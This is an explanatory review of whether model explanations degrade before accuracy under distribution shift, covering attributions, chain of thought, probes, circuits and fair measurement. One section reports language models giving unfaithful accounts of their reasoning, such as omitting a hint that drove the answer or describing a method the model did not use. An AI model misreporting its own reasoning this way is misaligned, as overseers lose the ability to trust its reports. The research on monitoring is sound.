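# Do explanations degrade before behaviour under distribution shift?

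## What would it mean for an explanation to degrade before behaviour?

Developers train a machine-learning model on one body of data and use it on another, and the two seldom match for long. As the new inputs stop resembling the old ones, the model's behaviour (its outputs, usually scored by accuracy) may get worse. Explanations of why it gave those outputs, whether drawn from the model or written by it, may get worse too. Which gets worse first matters because the people who run a model can often compute an explanation long before they learn whether the output was right.

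*Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) describes a hypothetical camera that feeds pictures to a face-detection model and slowly rotates on its mount because its hinge is failing. A robust model's predictions hold for a while despite the tilt, but the pixel regions behind them change from early on. Shanbhag and colleagues suggest that this change "can serve as an early warning system". They offered the example as a reason to look beyond predictions, but left the problem for future work and did not test the warning. The example also doesn't specify what has gone wrong with the explanation while the camera tilts, or what event the warning is supposed to precede.

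### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or validate a model (the reference data) and the data the model now receives. Inputs that resemble the reference data are in-distribution, while those that differ from it in some stated way are out-of-distribution (OOD).

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of correct answers for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) gives the example of a model that detects COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. The model is trained on hospital recordings, made in silent rooms with clean starts and stops. It is then used on recordings the public makes by phone, with background noise and clips that begin mid-cough. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives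 a visual example, in which a model is trained on photographs of dogs and then given drawings of dogs. The rotating camera is also a case of covariate shift, because tilting a face does not change the correct answer.

In a concept shift, the correct answer for a given input changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of an article that is local news for a newspaper in one place and world news for a newspaper in another. Language models face this problem whenever facts change. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a model whose training ended before 2023 may still place the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami.

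New inputs may also belong to a class absent from the training data, as when a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is given a fox. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls this semantic shift, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) classifies it as label shift, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* classifies it as covariate shift.

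Explanations are more likely to degrade first in some of these cases than in others. If the correct answers change but the inputs do not, a fixed model gives the same outputs and explanations as before while its accuracy falls. That drop can't be detected from the model and its inputs alone, so Mougan Navarro treats labelled data as indispensable for identifying concept shift. With an unseen class, the model is wrong from the first fox onwards, because every answer it can give is wrong. Explanations have the most opportunity to degrade first under covariate shift, because a model can stay accurate for some time while its inputs drift.

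### Four kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores how much each input feature, such as a word in a text, contributed to an output. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the phrase "a sometimes tedious film", shading each word according to its influence on a classifier's output. Many attribution methods use Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the prediction changes when that feature is added to each possible subset of the other features. The scores sum to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. For a linear model with independent features, the score of feature i is aᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean.

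A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning that a language model writes out before or alongside its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical response notes that the third side is missing, applies the Pythagorean theorem to get 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. The model produces this text itself, and later steps can build on earlier ones, so a chain of thought is both an explanation and behaviour.

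A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an output. They label a set of inputs, run them through the model and fit the probe to predict the labels from the activations. The probe then gives a score, such as the likelihood that a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that probes detect correlations. A high score is evidence that the activations carry the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses it, so a probe is an explanation only in a loose sense.

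A circuit is a subset of a network's components that carries out a particular task. To find one, researchers treat the network as a graph, intervene on its parts and keep those that affect the result. This gives them a diagram and a description of what each part does. According to Barez and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues traced two kinds of component in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum 36 + 59. One worked like a lookup table for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and the other calculated the addition. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying, and did not mention the lookup. So a circuit explanation and a model's own explanation can conflict even on a familiar kind of sum.

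### Three meanings of "degrade"

The weakest meaning is that the explanation changes, which is explanation drift. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann et al., 2023) measures it as a statistical distance between the explanations of a model's predictions on training data and on new data. It also gives an example of harmless drift. A model adds two numbers, the first between 0 and 1 in training and the second between 1 and 2. In the new data the ranges swap. The sums have the same distribution, and if the sum is still the correct answer, the model is just as accurate. Yet by the linear formula above, the average score of the first number goes from 0 to +1 and that of the second from 0 to −1, which would set off a drift alarm even though the model needs no repair.

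A changed explanation may also be a correct report of a changed computation. Ju and colleagues call it a logic trap to conclude that an attribution method is unreliable because its attributions shift. A model can give two similar inputs the same label through different computations. The shared label is weak evidence that the computations match, since with two classes even random reasoning would produce the same label half the time. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) includes a related theorem that if a model's output can jump under arbitrarily small changes to the input, any explanation that tracks the model must also be unstable.

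When the camera tilts, the eyes and mouth land on different pixels, and a good attribution method will highlight those pixels instead. The attributions over pixel regions then change even if the model still uses eyes and mouths as before. This change seems to be useful evidence that the camera has moved, but weaker evidence that the model is about to fail.

In a stronger sense, an explanation degrades when it stops being faithful, meaning that it no longer matches what drove the output. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. In the triangle example, the prompt could include a false hint that the three sides add up to 32 cm. The model may copy the figure and answer 32 without mentioning the hint. Its reasoning then reads almost exactly as it did before but omits the real cause of the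 answer. An explanation can therefore become unfaithful with hardly any drift, and it can also drift while remaining faithful.

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, separates these properties in an experiment on card-fraud data. The data are in time order, and in the four later windows between 54% and 70% of the input features had drifted, with no detectable change in how the features relate to fraud. To test faithfulness, Ozechi replaced the five features that an explanation ranked highest with their median training values and measured how much the detector's score changed. A large change means that the explanation had identified features that influenced the score.

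For a detector that Ozechi never retrained, the share of importance held by the top five features barely changed between the first and last windows, from 0.18 to 0.17, while the F1 score, which combines missed frauds and false alarms, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Fraud also became somewhat rarer, which may explain part of that fall, but the detector still became clearly worse while its explanations kept much the same shape. When Ozechi did retrain, explanations from the old model were consistently less faithful to the new model than fresh explanations were, and the gap stayed about the same from window to window. This suggests that the change of model caused the gap more than mounting drift did.

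An explanation must also have been faithful before the shift for its faithfulness to degrade. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can approximate a network well on average over a task but poorly on individual inputs. Such an explanation was already flawed before the shift, so a low faithfulness score on unfamiliar data is little evidence of degradation unless it is compared with the score on familiar data.

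The remaining possibility is that the tool that produces the explanation stops working. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short inputs fail to generalise to long ones. The underlying model may still handle the long inputs well, but they fall outside the probe's own training distribution. Circuits have the same weakness to some extent, because researchers find them on a chosen dataset. Attribution methods compute new scores for each input, although usually against a baseline from the reference data, and a chain of thought involves no separate tool.

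A tool can also get worse at one job while still doing another well. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studies an internal feature of a language model that tracks a particular name in a sentence. On reworded prompts, the feature still distinguished sentences where the name played the relevant role from other sentences, with an AUROC of 1.00. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But removing the feature changed the model's output less than it did on the original prompts. Whether the feature degraded therefore depends on whether it is used to monitor the model or to steer it.

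### Three senses of "before"

"Before" can mean at a milder shift rather than earlier in time. An experimenter could rotate the test images by 5 degrees, then 10, then 15, and note the angle at which the explanations degrade and the angle at which accuracy does. The order depends on choices about how to compare the two declines fairly.

The explanation can also degrade at an earlier date in deployment, which is what the operator of the camera cares about. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) reports an incident at Google in October 2019, when an engineer received an alert that one input feature had lost importance in a model that recommends content to billions of users. An infrastructure migration had left the feature missing from many examples. The engineer retrained the model, two other features took over, and quality recovered. The alert was valuable, but the loss of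 importance came together with a large drop in accuracy, and nothing in the account places the alert before that drop. The alert may only have come before the labels that would have revealed the drop.

For language models, "before" can also be measured on a finer scale, by token within a single response. The onset is the token at which a failure begins. An alarm raised before that token is an early warning, and any later alarm detects a failure already under way. The onset can be hard to locate. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues showing that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A flaw in the written reasoning could therefore appear well before the final answer is written but after the model has settled on it.

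An explanation that degrades at a smaller shift than behaviour does will not necessarily degrade earlier in time. If attributions shift at 5 degrees of tilt and accuracy falls at 20, then attributions will shift about fifteen weeks before accuracy falls when a hinge slips one degree a week, but there will be no warning if the hinge snaps. The Google migration was closer to a sudden change than a gradual one.

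### Why the order matters

Explanations would be useful as a warning mainly because operators usually don't learn the right answers in time to monitor accuracy directly. Taly and Sato note that in fraud detection, credit lending and online advertising, the true outcome may arrive days, weeks or months after the prediction. Some outcomes never arrive. Mougan Navarro observes that a lender eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid but learns nothing about the applicants it turned away, so the labels it does get are a biased sample. A signal that needs no labels could prompt someone to hold back the predictions, inspect the inputs or retrain the model while there are still few errors.

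Cloud providers have built products on this hope. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* says that a change in a key feature's attribution often signals a change that can affect accuracy. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives an invented example from college admissions, where the SAT score's attribution falls from 0.70 in training to 0.10 in live use and class rank's rises from 0.05 to 0.70. Amazon's service compares how features rank by attribution in training and in live use, on a scale where 1 means no change. The example scores 0.69, and any score below 0.90 triggers an alert. Amazon closed the monitoring product to new customers on 30 July 2026.

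Whether such alerts track falling accuracy has to be tested, but there are already reasons to doubt it. *Feature salience* (2026) objects that attribution methods are not intended to detect distribution shifts, and that the user still has to judge whether a relationship the model relies on will hold in production. Taly and Sato themselves give an example in which accuracy falls from perfect to zero without triggering an alert. The correct answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, but the model has learned to repeat the first input. This always works in training, where the second input is always 0. In production the second input is always 1, so the model is always wrong. The attributions stay the same because the model ignores the second input, whose attribution is therefore always zero, and the first input behaves as it did in training.

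## How can the order of decline be measured fairly?

Suppose an experimenter corrupts a set of test images in steps, from severity 0 (clean) to severity 5. At each step they record the classifier's accuracy and how closely its explanations agree with those for the clean versions of the same images. These are invented results:

| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 90 | 88 | 84 | 70 | 45 | 20 |
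| Explanation agreement | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The classifier chooses among ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. This attribution method samples at random, so two runs on the same clean image agree at only 0.60, and agreement starts there instead of at 1. Explanations of unrelated images agree at 0.20.

### Why the raw curves cannot be compared

Between severities 0 and 5, accuracy drops by 70 percentage points and explanation agreement drops by 0.32. These drops can't be compared directly because they have different units. The measures also have different floors, 10% for accuracy and 0.20 for agreement.

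Measures of explanation quality and accuracy also differ in how noisy they are. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy of 90% is about one percentage point, so a fall from 90% to 88% could be chance if the two accuracies were measured on different images. An experimenter who looks for the first statistically significant drop will tend to find it in the less noisy measure, even if both decline together.

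Accuracy scores each image as right or wrong, while most explanation scores are continuous. An image counts as correct until another class overtakes the right one, so the model's support for the right class may shrink over several severity levels without lowering accuracy. An overlap score registers even small changes in the explanation over the same range. Explanations can therefore appear to degrade first simply because their measure is more sensitive.

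### The retained fraction

One way to put the curves on a common scale is to ask how much of each measure's usable range is left. For a measure M at severity s, the retained fraction is

R(s) = (M(s) − floor) / (M(0) − floor)

The fraction of its range that a measure retains is (current value − floor)/(clean value − floor), which equals 1 on clean data and 0 at the floor. At severity 3, accuracy retains (70 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.75 of its range, and agreement retains (0.35 − 0.20)/(0.60 − 0.20) = 0.375.

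| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy retained | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Agreement retained | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Agreement loses half its range between severities 2 and 3, and accuracy loses half between 3 and 4. By this criterion, explanations fall first.

Now suppose an operator sets alarm lines at 80% accuracy and an agreement of 0.30. Accuracy is below its line at severity 3, but agreement doesn't go below 0.30 until severity 5, so accuracy crosses its line first. Both lines look reasonable, but on the common scale the accuracy alarm goes off once an eighth of the range is gone, while the explanation alarm doesn't go off until three quarters is gone.

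The floors matter as much as the lines. If the experimenter left them out and divided each score by its starting value, accuracy at severity 4 would be 45/90 and agreement would be 0.30/0.60. Both equal one half, so the two would tie.

Even with the right floors, the order depends on how much loss counts as a fall. The two retained curves cross at a little over 0.2, so accuracy would be the first to drop to a fifth of its range. Publishing the whole curves is therefore safer than publishing a single crossing point. The severity scale matters less, because relabelling the steps moves both curves together, which changes the size of the gap but not the order.

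### Controls that a claim about order needs

To show convincingly that explanations degrade before behaviour, a study needs paired inputs, a floor for explanation similarity estimated from unrelated inputs, and a continuous measure of behaviour. It also needs to fix the threshold for decline on validation data and compare the explanations with output confidence.

Pairing means explaining the same image before and after the shift. This matters because two different photographs usually have different explanations, whatever the state of the model. If the shift moves the object within the frame, as with the rotating camera, the experimenter should also realign the explanations before comparing them.

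A correlation between the two declines does not show which came first, so the curves themselves have to be compared. *AR2* (2025), which describes a method for repairing image classifiers, reports that heatmap misalignment on corrupted images correlates strongly with lost accuracy. But heatmap alignment and accuracy both fall as corruption gets stronger, so they would correlate even if one always fell well before the other. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) addresses part of this problem by measuring drift in a model's internal states and prediction error on the same corrupted images, then subtracting the average at each severity from both. A correlation of 0.63 remains, so at a given severity the corruption types that cause more drift also tend to cause more errors. This is good evidence that drift and error are linked, but it does not show which starts first.

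The floor should be measured, because intuition about these scores is poor. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) compared attributions for original and altered images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method Integrated Gradients scored 0.603 for rank correlation and 0.060 for overlap among the 100 highest-scoring values. These scores differ by a factor of ten, but they also have different floors. The correlation was rescaled, with 0.5 meaning no relation, so its retained fraction is only about 0.21. The chance level for the overlap is close to zero, because each attribution contains about 150,000 values.

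A random heatmap is sometimes too weak a baseline for measuring how far an explanation has declined. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested heatmaps for a detector of AI-generated and AI-edited photographs in marketplace reviews, scoring how well each map picked out the part of a photograph that an AI tool had edited. Their selected map scored 0.466, well above 0.170 for a random map. However, a blob in the centre of the image, drawn without consulting the detector, scored 0.462. The selected map beat that baseline by only 0.004, which leaves almost no range in which to measure a decline.

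The usable range also depends on the model. Kuturin and colleagues blurred the regions that each map highlighted and measured how much the detector's score changed. No map did better than a random one on an earlier version of the detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, but 12 of 17 did on the final version. If explanations already score at the floor on clean data, the denominator of the retained fraction is about zero, so the order of decline is undefined.

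A natural continuous measure of behaviour is the margin between the winning answer's score and the runner-up's. On labelled data, an experimenter can instead use the right answer's lead over its strongest rival, which turns negative when the model is wrong, or the loss, which rises as the model gives the right answer less probability. It's important that the measure refers to the right answer because, as *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out, corruption can flatten or sharpen a model's distribution over answers, and a sharper distribution may reflect stronger evidence or an overconfident error.

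A thresholded measure can be misleading. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One classifier flagged 42.4% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the original hospital but only 0.8% at Stanford. Its AUROC for edema at Stanford was still 0.83, which means it usually ranked patients with edema above patients without it, but the cut-off no longer suited its scores. An experimenter who plotted only the share of cases flagged would conclude that behaviour had collapsed, whereas AUROC would show that it was still fairly good.

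The order of decline also depends on where the alarm thresholds are set. In the invented example, raising the explanation threshold from 0.30 to 0.45 would set off that alarm at severity 2 and reverse the order, so anyone who chooses thresholds after seeing the test results can get the order they want. Kuturin and colleagues chose every decision threshold on validation data and carried it over unchanged. When comparing two alarms, it would also be fair to set the thresholds so that both go off equally often on clean validation data, say for 1 batch in 100. A threshold set on validation data may still work badly after a shift, as in the edema result, so the comparison should also include a threshold-free measure.

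The last control is a comparison with output confidence, which the model produces anyway. If confidence falls as early as explanations degrade, the operator gains little from computing explanations. Chapagai and colleagues made this comparison on individual predictions. For each finding that a classifier flagged, they measured how strongly the heatmap was concentrated on the chest and tested whether this separated correct flags from wrong ones. The AUROC of this heatmap measure ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 across two models and three sites. The distance between the classifier's score and its cut-off, a simple form of confidence, had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69.

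They then built an error detector from confidence and the model's consistency between an image and its mirror image, calibrated it at the original hospital, and added the heatmap measure. The confidence intervals ruled out a gain of more than 0.011 in AUROC at any site. In Hanoi, adding the measure lowered the detector's AUROC by 0.023 for one of the models. The detector had learned that predictions with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, but the relationship was reversed there. This experiment tests error detection at a fixed shift, not the order of decline, and it uses only one summary of a heatmap. Still, it shows that a signal can respond to a new hospital without improving on confidence for detecting errors.

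### A student project on CIFAR-10

A 2025 student project for a Stanford course reported that explanations fail before accuracy in classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. It also claimed that its explanation signal detected 87% of failures with 6% false alarms. The project addresses the right question, but its main evidence does not establish which fails first.

That evidence is a set of low overlaps, from 0.10 to 0.16, between the explanations of different images. Heatmaps for a frog and a truck should overlap little even when the model works perfectly, so low values alone don't indicate failure. The project also doesn't report how much overlap to expect by chance. If overlap means the shared area divided by the combined area, two randomly placed regions would score about 0.11 when each covers a fifth of the image and 0.14 when each covers a quarter. Unrelated heatmaps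 could therefore produce the reported values under any conditions.

Overlaps for the same image can be much higher. *AtomEx* (2026), which introduces a method for explaining image classifiers, compares the highlighted regions before and after adding noise, and keeps only images whose predicted class stays the same. On 43 images from a beagle-recognition task, the overlap under mild noise was 0.66 for Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, and 0.58 for Integrated Gradients. Stronger noise lowered these to 0.48 and 0.39, while another method, attention rollout, still scored 0.83. The sample is small, but the choice of explanation method has a large effect on the overlap even when the prediction does not change.

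The project also measured its overlaps on test sets where accuracy had already collapsed. Both measures were already low, so the data can't show which fell first. The detection rate doesn't show the order either, because an alarm can detect 87% of failures without going off before any of them. The 6% false alarm rate may also be too high. If 10 batches in 1,000 were failing, the alarm would catch about 9 of them and go off for about 59 healthy ones.

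The project had clean and corrupted versions of the same images, which could have provided a real test. The students could have tracked each image's explanation overlap and margin as the corruption got stronger, subtracted the overlap between unrelated images, and recorded which measure lost half its range first. They could then have checked whether output confidence fell later than the explanations did. The reported order may still be right for these models, but the overlaps are not evidence for it.

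### Paired studies of corrupted images

In a later, more careful comparison, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rotated, shifted, brightened, compressed or added noise to about 70,000 images, and compared attributions only where the predicted class stayed the same. This excludes explanations that changed because the prediction did. In the remaining pairs, any difference in attributions means the explanation changed before the predicted class did.

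On ImageNet, Grad-CAM heatmaps kept most of their ordering, with a rank correlation of about 0.93 once the rescaling is undone, but the overlap among their 100 highest-scoring values was only 0.31. Whether the heatmaps appear nearly unchanged or largely changed therefore depends on the measure. Grad-CAM probably has a higher rank correlation because it enlarges a small grid of scores into a smooth map.

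This design tests each alteration at only one strength, so it can't produce a curve. The filter also ignores confidence, so a prediction that nearly changed still counts as unchanged. As the alterations get stronger, the images that pass the filter will increasingly be the easy ones.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar follow good practice by reporting the share of pairs that survived, but their figures are inconsistent. Their highest survival rates for the five alterations average 41%, yet they report an average of 63% for ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 results are also of little use for comparison with accuracy, because the models still chose among the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

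*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) has the best data for comparing whole curves. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on a list of concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then calculates the class from those scores. The scores serve as the explanation. Zhang and colleagues ran three such models on clean and corrupted versions of every test image, with ten types of corruption at five severities. They used ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species.

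They recorded accuracy and two measures of agreement with the clean explanation. The first is the rank correlation across all concepts. The second is the overlap between the five highest-scoring concepts before and after corruption, which is the number of concepts in both lists divided by the number in either. They did not measure floors for agreement, so the table below uses an assumed floor of zero. It shows the first severity at which each measure has lost more than half of its range, for three conditions with different results. The DCBM model's concepts are clusters of image fragments, while LF-CBM's concepts come from text.

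| Model, images and corruption | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM, ImageNet, motion blur | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| LF-CBM, CUB, random missing pixels | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| DCBM, CIFAR-10, fog | not by 5 | 5 | 2 |

By top-five overlap, explanations fall first in all three conditions and in all 90 combinations of model, dataset and corruption. A higher floor would only strengthen this result. But the starting value favours it. Each clean explanation is compared with itself, so agreement starts at 1, and even a harmless reordering of closely ranked concepts counts as a loss. A fairer starting value would be the agreement between the explanations for two harmless variants of an image, such as slightly different crops.

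By rank correlation, explanations and accuracy tie in the first condition, accuracy falls first in the second, and explanations fall first in the third. The tie is typical of ImageNet. Averaged over all ten corruptions at severity 5, the three models retain 0.41 to 0.48 of their rank correlation and 0.39 to 0.47 of their accuracy.

The result for CUB is more fragile. Interpolated between severities, accuracy falls halfway to its floor at a severity of about 2.2, and rank correlation does so at about 4.1. If the true floor for correlation were 0.22, the lowest value measured for this model on CUB, both would reach halfway at about 2.2 and accuracy would no longer fall first.

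The CIFAR-10 result does not depend on the floor in this way, since a higher floor would make explanations fall even earlier. For DCBM on CIFAR-10, rank correlation loses half its range before accuracy does under all ten corruptions. This supports the student project's conclusion better than the project's own overlaps do, although it concerns concept scores and not heatmaps.

Part of DCBM's instability comes from how it scales its concept scores. The raw scores are nearly equal, and the model divides each one by its tiny normal spread before calculating the class. In a photograph of a cockatoo, missing pixels lowered the top concept's raw score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The scaled score fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model changed its answer to an egret. Across ImageNet at severity 5, the overall magnitude of the raw scores changed by less than 0.1%, while the top concept changed in 91% of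 images. An experimenter who tracked only that magnitude would find almost no drift. The ranking of the scaled scores is the more relevant measure here because the model uses those scores to calculate the class.

Zhang and colleagues measured whether explanations stayed the same, not whether they remained faithful, and did not report margins or output confidence at each severity. On CIFAR-10, the right class's lead over the wrong classes may have been shrinking as fast as the models' concepts were changing. Accuracy may have held up only because a wrong class had not yet overtaken the right one on many images.

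## Why can explanations and predictions change at different points?

A few linear models are enough to show that either accuracy or explanations can change without the other. Explanations therefore don't have to change first, even though accuracy is unaffected by any change that doesn't flip a prediction.

### Examples with linear models

Suppose a model adds two features, f(x) = x₁ + x₂, and a shift raises the first by 2 and lowers the second by 2. The output stays the same because the changes cancel. But under the linear Shapley formula, each feature's attribution changes by its weight times the change in its value. Both weights are 1, so the attributions change by +2 and −2. A detector that compares attributions, such as the one Mougan and colleagues propose, could register this shift, but a monitor that tracks only outputs could not.

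Changes in individual attributions can cancel out because many attribution methods constrain only the total. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines completeness as the requirement that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's prediction for the input and its prediction for a baseline input. With 1,000 features, there are 999 independent ways to change the attributions without changing their sum.

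Completeness also means that if the output changes and the baseline doesn't, at least one attribution must change, but the change can be tiny. If a score is 0.01 above the cut-off, lowering one feature's contribution by 0.02 flips the prediction and leaves the explanation looking almost the same. The prediction can also change when the score being explained doesn't. Suppose class A's score is x₁ and class B's is x₂. When the input changes from (3, 1) to (3, 4), the prediction changes from A to B, but the attributions for A's score stay the same because x₁ does. Attributions for the margin, x₁ − x₂, would change.

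Under concept shift, explanations don't reflect the model's loss of accuracy. For example, a lender's model might approve everyone who earns more than 30,000 a year, which is exactly the income borrowers need to repay. Then rents rise, and borrowers need 40,000. If applicants' incomes are spread evenly between 20,000 and 60,000, the model is now wrong about the quarter who earn between 30,000 and 40,000, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Every applicant still gets the same output and the same attributions.

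An explanation can also stay constant when the inputs do change. The gradient, one of the simplest attributions, is the rate at which the output changes with each feature. For a linear model, it equals the weights at every input. Suppose a linear model is trained on fields that received up to 10 litres of water a day and learns that crop yield is twice the amount of water. At 20 litres, the crop drowns and yields nothing. The model predicts a yield of 40, and its gradient is still 2, as it was when the predictions were right.

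A Shapley attribution would have changed in the crop example, because it depends on how far the amount of water is from its average. In the cancellation example, the Shapley attributions also changed while the gradient stayed at (1, 1). So whether the explanation or the prediction changes first can depend on the attribution method, even when the model and the shift are the same.

### When does a gradient turn before a prediction flips?

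In a nonlinear model the gradient varies from input to input, so its stability can be compared with that of the prediction. Three quantities matter at a given input:

- m is the margin, the winning score minus the runner-up's.
- g is the length of the margin's gradient, which is how fast the margin falls in the steepest direction.
- c is the curvature, the most that this gradient can change per unit of distance.

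Moving the input in the steepest direction lowers the margin by about g per unit, so the prediction can flip at a distance of about m/g. Over the same distance the gradient changes by at most c per unit, so the change can become as large as the gradient itself at about g/c. The explanation can therefore move first if g/c is less than m/g, which is the same as

cm > g².

If m = 2 and g = 1, the prediction can flip at a distance of 2. When c = 5, the gradient can turn appreciably at a distance of 0.2, long before the prediction flips. When c = 0.1, the gradient does not turn appreciably until a distance of 10, so the prediction flips first.

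This estimate of the flipping distance ignores the fact that curvature can also make the margin fall faster. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derived a bound that takes this into account. They worked with the loss of a two-class model, but the same algebra applies to the margin. The smallest change that flips the prediction has a length of at least

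(g/c) × (√(1 + 2cm/g²) − 1).

For c = 5 this gives 0.72 instead of 2, and for c = 0.1 it gives 1.83. The order stays the same in both cases, but with c = 5 the explanation's lead shrinks from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3.6. The condition that guarantees the gradient can turn first becomes cm > 1.5g².

The order can therefore differ between inputs to the same model. With g = 1 and c = 5, the gradient can turn first wherever the margin is above 0.3. Closer to the decision boundary, the prediction may flip first. The order also depends on what counts as an appreciable turn. If a change one tenth as large as the gradient were enough, the input would have to move only a tenth as far to change the explanation, and the explanation would change first at far more inputs.

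A stable explanation doesn't imply a stable prediction. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) points out that a gradient can be large and still barely change across a neighbourhood. The margin then falls quickly while the explanation stays almost the same.

### What the local argument leaves out

The argument describes the worst case, and the worst direction for the prediction may not be the worst for the explanation. If an input moves along a contour of constant margin, the prediction never flips, but the gradient may turn a long way. If the input moves straight towards the decision boundary and the curvature is also greatest in that direction, the gradient gets longer without turning, so a heatmap that shows only relative importance would look the same.

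Real shifts seldom follow either of these directions. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) relates robustness against worst-case changes to robustness against random noise. In d dimensions, a random step has about 1/√d of its length along any particular direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the margin falls about 55 times more slowly under random noise than in the steepest direction. If nearly all the curvature lies in one direction, the gradient also changes about 55 times more slowly. The explanation and prediction would then change in the same order as before, but neither distance would accurately predict when they change.

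The approximation also assumes that the slope and curvature at one input still apply some distance away. Tilting a camera by 20 degrees changes most of the pixels in an image, so the slope and curvature at the original image may be of little use for predicting what the model does with the tilted one.

The formula does not work for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. These networks are piecewise linear, so the gradient is constant within each region of the input space and can jump at the boundaries between regions. The curvature is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the formula would wrongly predict that the explanation never changes.

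*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) compares two other distances, from the input to the edge of its region and from the input to the decision boundary. The edge lies where some hidden unit switches on or off. The distance to each switching point is the size of the unit's input divided by the length of that input's gradient, which has the same form as m/g. If the decision boundary is closer than the edge, the prediction flips before the gradient changes. If the edge is closer, the gradient may jump first, although Lee and colleagues note that neighbouring regions can have the same gradient.

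Croce and colleagues found that the regions are small in normally trained networks, which favours an early change in the explanation. Their training method pushes both boundaries away from the training points, so whether the explanation or the prediction changes first can depend on training. A practical way to measure curvature in a ReLU network is to record how much the gradient changes over a small but finite step, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did.

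### A rough check on trained networks

The measurements in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) allow a rough test of the formula. The researchers trained image classifiers on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, using a smooth approximation to ReLU so that curvature was well defined. They divided the curvature by the gradient length to get c/g, the inverse of the distance at which the gradient turns. They also measured accuracy after an attack that searched for the most damaging change of a given size. The table shows three of their models, with the turning distance calculated from the average c/g.

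| Training | Average c/g | Turning distance | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy after an attack of size 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 271 | 0.004 | 77 | 38 |
| Low curvature | 70 | 0.014 | 77 | 40 |
| Low curvature and small gradients | 25 | 0.040 | 77 | 63 |

In the standard model, an attack of size 0.1 cuts accuracy by about half, but the gradient can change direction at an estimated 0.004, so the explanation can change at roughly a twenty-seventh of the distance. In the third model, accuracy halves at slightly more than 0.2, about five times the distance at which the gradient can change direction, so explanations still change first, but by a smaller ratio.

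The two distances can change separately, as they do in the second model. Its gradients change direction almost four times further from the input than the standard model's, but the attack is nearly as damaging. All three models have the same clean accuracy, so it can't be used to judge how stable their explanations are.

These comparisons are approximate because they combine an average curvature with the accuracy of a whole test set, and because Srinivas and colleagues measured the loss instead of the margin. They also concern worst-case changes. But when Srinivas and colleagues added random noise to the inputs, the low-curvature models' gradients were about ten times more stable, so curvature seems to matter for ordinary noise too.

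### The attacks behind the theory

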